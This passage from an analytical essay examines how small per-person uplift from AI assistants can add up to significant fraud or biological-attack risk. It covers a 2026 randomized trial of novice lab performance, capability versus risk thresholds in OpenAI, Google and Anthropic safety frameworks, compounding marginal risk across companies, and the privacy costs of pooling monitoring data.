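The two groups together would outnumber all the would-be fraudsters in the country. A trial with 1,000 people in each group would show a significant difference about 6% of the time, hardly more often than if AI made no difference. An evaluator could therefore run a large, careful trial, correctly report no significant uplift, and approve a model that leads to 200 more frauds a year.

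Biological attacks involve far fewer people but much greater harm per success. If 500 people a year attempted one and AI raised their success rate from 1.0% to 1.2%, there would be one extra successful attack a year on average. A study comparing people with and without AI would need about 43,000 people in each group to detect that change.

### A randomized trial in biology

Real trials are much smaller. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public one on laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the latest models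 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

The main question was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. Among 1,000 such novices, the effect of AI could be anywhere from about 50 fewer successes to about 107 more.

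The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Some other results favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. When the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data, they estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. But people who used the AI more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single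 AI model.

The trial makes it unlikely that these models increased novices' success at these tasks fivefold. It can't rule out a doubling, or the smaller increases that matter when there are many actors. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, so their success rates don't measure the chance of carrying out an attack.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

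### Help to one actor or harm to everyone

AI companies usually use capability thresholds to decide whether a model is too dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines these as capabilities beyond which a system is considered to pose too much risk. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that most describe such thresholds.

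OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a typical example. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats. An evaluator can check this without knowing how many novices will try. But the risk OpenAI associates with the threshold is that attacks become more likely and more frequent, which depends on how many people try as well as how much the model helps each of them.

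The cybersecurity thresholds come closer to addressing total uplift. A model reaches "High" if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. This threshold exists partly because such a model could increase the volume of existing attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the company's model Astra had reached the next level, "Critical". Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with little human direction. This finding concerns what the model can do and includes no estimate of how many more attacks will succeed.

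A risk threshold limits the harm directly. In one example from Koessler and colleagues, the chance that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. A risk threshold can also limit a total, such as "AI adds no more than 100 successful frauds a year".

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds but harder to use, because estimates of risk from AI are still highly unreliable. A company that had to stay below a risk limit would also have an incentive to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

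In the fraud example, a limit of 100 extra frauds among 200,000 people allows AI to raise the success rate by at most

100 / 200,000 = 0.05 percentage points.

If the number of would-be fraudsters using the model doubles, the acceptable increase halves to 0.025 points. A capability threshold derived this way must become stricter as more people use the model, even if the model stays the same.

However, a risk threshold for one system doesn't limit the total risk from all systems. The UK nuclear industry, which Koessler and colleagues use as an example, considers it unacceptable for a plant to pose a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000. That rule doesn't limit the number of plants, just as a limit for each AI system wouldn't limit the number of systems. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to define risk thresholds, and a regulator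 could also set one for all systems together.

### Harms too gradual for the frameworks

The company frameworks focus on catastrophes, so many small crimes may never reach their thresholds. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If each fraud costs the victim $5,000, the 200 extra frauds cost $1 million. It would take 20 million extra frauds to cause $100 billion in damage.

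OpenAI also reserves its closest tracking for capabilities whose severe harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm that builds up over years but can be remedied can fail this condition, even if the total is enormous. OpenAI has other rules against misuse such as fraud, but the framework doesn't require it to estimate the total harm before releasing a model.

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is a useful precedent. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework because it didn't fit the new criteria, and said that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead restrict political campaigning through its terms of service and monitor use for violations. Harmful manipulation, including coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion, has since returned as a category in OpenAI's *Frontier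 Governance Framework*, a separate document about legal requirements. A company can therefore decide that a harm needs action by society and still have to assess its own part in it.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what is already available. If anyone can already get the same help from another model, a new release adds little risk. This calculation is sensible for one release decision but can go wrong over many.

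Suppose that twenty companies release models one after another, and each release increases the number of successful attacks by 2% compared with the situation just before it. Each company can correctly describe its addition as small. Together they increase the number by

1.02²⁰ − 1 ≈ 49%.

An assessor who compared every release with the situation before the first one would notice this growth. If the limit were a 5% increase, the third release would push the total over it, because three 2% increases compound to about 6.1%. The third company might object that its release does no more damage than either of the first two.

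A second problem arises even if every company calculates its marginal risk perfectly. Suppose two companies offer equally useful assistants, and any fraudster refused by one would switch to the other. If either company withdrew its assistant, the 200 extra frauds would still happen, so each company's marginal risk is zero. If both withdrew, there would be 200 fewer frauds. The companies are therefore together responsible for the whole increase, even though their marginal risks add up to zero. Parfit's conclusion about the torturers, that an act can be wrong because of what a set of acts does together, also applies to these companies.

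### How three companies compare their models with others

In their frameworks, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic define at least some dangerous capabilities against a fixed baseline, but all three also take account of what competitors have released.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for Google DeepMind models whose help with weapons results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the amount of harm multiplied by its probability, so this wording could in principle include small uplifts to many people. Google also considers how widely it will deploy a model when it assesses the remaining risk. But at that stage, a competitor's model can count in favour of a release, because Google's own model probably adds little risk if the competitor's is equally capable and less well protected.

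Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why companies make such comparisons. An earlier version committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy calls this a collective action problem and separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

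| | A fixed point of comparison | How competitors' models can affect a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021, for help to novices with biological and chemical threats | It may reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google | No generative AI, for all its misuse thresholds | It may judge the added risk to be low if a similar public model has weaker safeguards |
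| Anthropic | The best AI models of 2023, for help with novel chemical and biological weapons | It may justify a release partly by marginal risk, but must then analyse its competitors and the benefits of going ahead |

Each company limits the use of this argument to some extent. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change, and it stays more protective than the competitor. But twenty companies could each decide that 2% isn't a meaningful increase. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so these conditions might change (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

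Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is small. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report the decision is based on. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, points out that these reports assess both overall and marginal risk, which gives Anthropic a way to signal that the whole industry has become too dangerous.

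None of the three frameworks sets a numerical limit on the harm that all companies' models may cause together, and no single company could enforce one. Google likewise expects its safeguards to protect society effectively only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection.

### Who can see the sum

No one can observe all three quantities needed to apply the model to real crimes: how many people attempt them, how often they succeed with AI, and how often they would have succeeded without it.

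A provider can see what people ask its own assistant. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings. Monitoring under the *Preparedness Framework* is meant partly to stop malicious users before they reach an "unacceptable scale of harm", which is a limit on what one user does over time. But a provider seldom learns whether a fraud succeeded. Harmful work can also span many requests, accounts and providers, so that no one company's records contain all of it.

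The police and the banks, by contrast, see many of the frauds but may not know which ones involved AI. In the example, the number of successful frauds rises from 2,000 to 2,200. If nothing else changed, chance alone would typically move the yearly number by only about 45, so a complete count would reveal an increase that a trial with thousands of people would miss. But a recession or a new payment app could easily change the number by 200, and some victims never report the fraud.

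Several providers could share information with each other, or a public authority could collect it from all of them:

| | What they could see | What they could limit | The cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | Requests and accounts on its own service | What its own models help with, and who may use them | It must examine its users' conversations and keep some of them |
| Several providers sharing information | People who seek harmful help from more than one of them | Help from members of the group, but not from other providers | A mistaken suspicion can follow someone from one company to the next |
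| A public authority | Reported crimes, and the data it can require from providers and banks | The rules for providers and banks, and the chance that criminals face prosecution | The state may gain access to private conversations |

Sharing would make each provider's refusals more effective. Suppose that half of the 200,000 fraudsters use one company's assistant, and the company blocks them all. If none switch, the number of extra frauds falls from 200 to 100. If 80% switch to an equally helpful competitor, it falls only to 180. A group of providers that recognized the same people could prevent some of this switching, but it couldn't control models that people download and run on their own computers.

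An authority can also reduce the harm without changing any AI model. If banks stopped half of the frauds that now succeed, the success rates would fall to 0.5% without AI and 0.55% with it. The number of extra frauds due to AI would drop to 100, and 1,000 other frauds would fail as well. An analyst who draws the boundary around a provider treats the banks as part of the environment and so can't consider this remedy.

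### What the sum costs in privacy

A system for finding fraudsters would mostly flag innocent people, because fraudsters are rare. Suppose that the providers together have 100 million users, 200,000 of whom are fraudsters, and that their detectors catch 90% of the fraudsters but wrongly flag 1% of everyone else. The detectors would flag 180,000 fraudsters and 998,000 innocent people, so about 85% of those flagged would be innocent. If the providers shared the names, some of these innocent people could lose access to every major assistant at once.

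Providers could share totals instead of names, which would protect individuals better but make the sum less accurate. If three companies each report 1,000 suspected fraudsters, there may be 3,000 people or the same 1,000 counted three times. An independent body could match the accounts and publish only the combined number, perhaps with added noise, as in the privacy budget. Users would then have to trust that body with their identities.

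Detecting a pattern that develops over months also requires keeping records for months. Anthropic has completed an internal study of how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Longer retention could help it find such patterns, but a data breach would then expose more conversations. Anyone setting a limit on cumulative uplift therefore has to decide how much surveillance is acceptable, as well as how much crime.

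### Writing the hazard

Within the provider boundary, an analyst could write:

"More than 1,000 accounts a month receive usable help with fraud after showing clear signs of fraudulent intent."

This passes the Handbook's three tests. It is a state of the deployment, which the provider can estimate from a sample of conversations. It leads to a loss in a worst-case environment, where the account holders act on the help and no bank stops them. The assistant can also do its job without the deployment being in this state, because that job doesn't include helping people who have revealed a plan to defraud someone.

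The hazard needs the words "clear signs" to pass the third test. A charity and a fake charity may ask for the same letter, so "the assistant helps people write persuasive letters to strangers" would fail the test, as "aircraft in flight" does. But with those words, the hazard leaves out everyone who hides their intentions, and the provider can't tell how many people do.

The number 1,000 is also hard to justify. If the accounts belong to 12,000 different people over a year, and AI raises each person's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, they commit 12 extra frauds. If the true increase is one point, they commit 120. Only a very large trial could measure the smaller increase, so the provider would have to set the limit without knowing how many frauds it allows.

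Within the population boundary, the hazard would be:

"The AI help available to would-be fraudsters from all providers is enough to add more than 100 successful frauds a year, given existing defences."

A provider couldn't use this hazard. It fails the first test when the boundary encloses only the provider, because it also depends on other companies' models, the banks and the number of fraudsters. It passes when the boundary encloses all of them. It passes the second test because frauds follow if people use the help, and the third because society can avoid the state without giving up AI, for instance by improving the banks' defences. If the banks in the example stopped half of the frauds, the number would fall to exactly 100.

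How much AI adds is hard to measure, because once most fraudsters use it, nobody can observe how often they would succeed without it. A fixed baseline helps, but it becomes outdated. Suppose 1.1% of 200,000 fraud attempts now succeed with AI. The success rate was 1.0% in the baseline year, but better bank security would since have cut it to 0.8% without AI. Comparing today with the baseline gives 200 extra frauds, but AI is responsible for 600.

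A financial regulator could avoid this problem by limiting the total number of successful frauds, whatever their cause, just as a licensing board could measure a shortage of skilled radiologists before anyone had explained it. Exceeding the limit would be enough to show that banks and providers needed to do more. To divide the limit among providers, the regulator would still have to estimate how much of the fraud depends on AI. It couldn't base their shares on marginal risk, which can be zero for each provider. It could count the frauds in which each provider's assistant played a part, but investigators would have to find out which assistant a criminal had used.

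For biological attacks, nobody can wait for a yearly total to exceed its limit, because one successful attack could kill thousands of people. A controller would have to act on earlier signs, such as how far novices get in supervised trials with each new generation of models. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, a larger share of people with AI completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, even though slightly fewer finished the core tasks. Measuring such partial progress regularly could alert a regulator before an attack succeeds.
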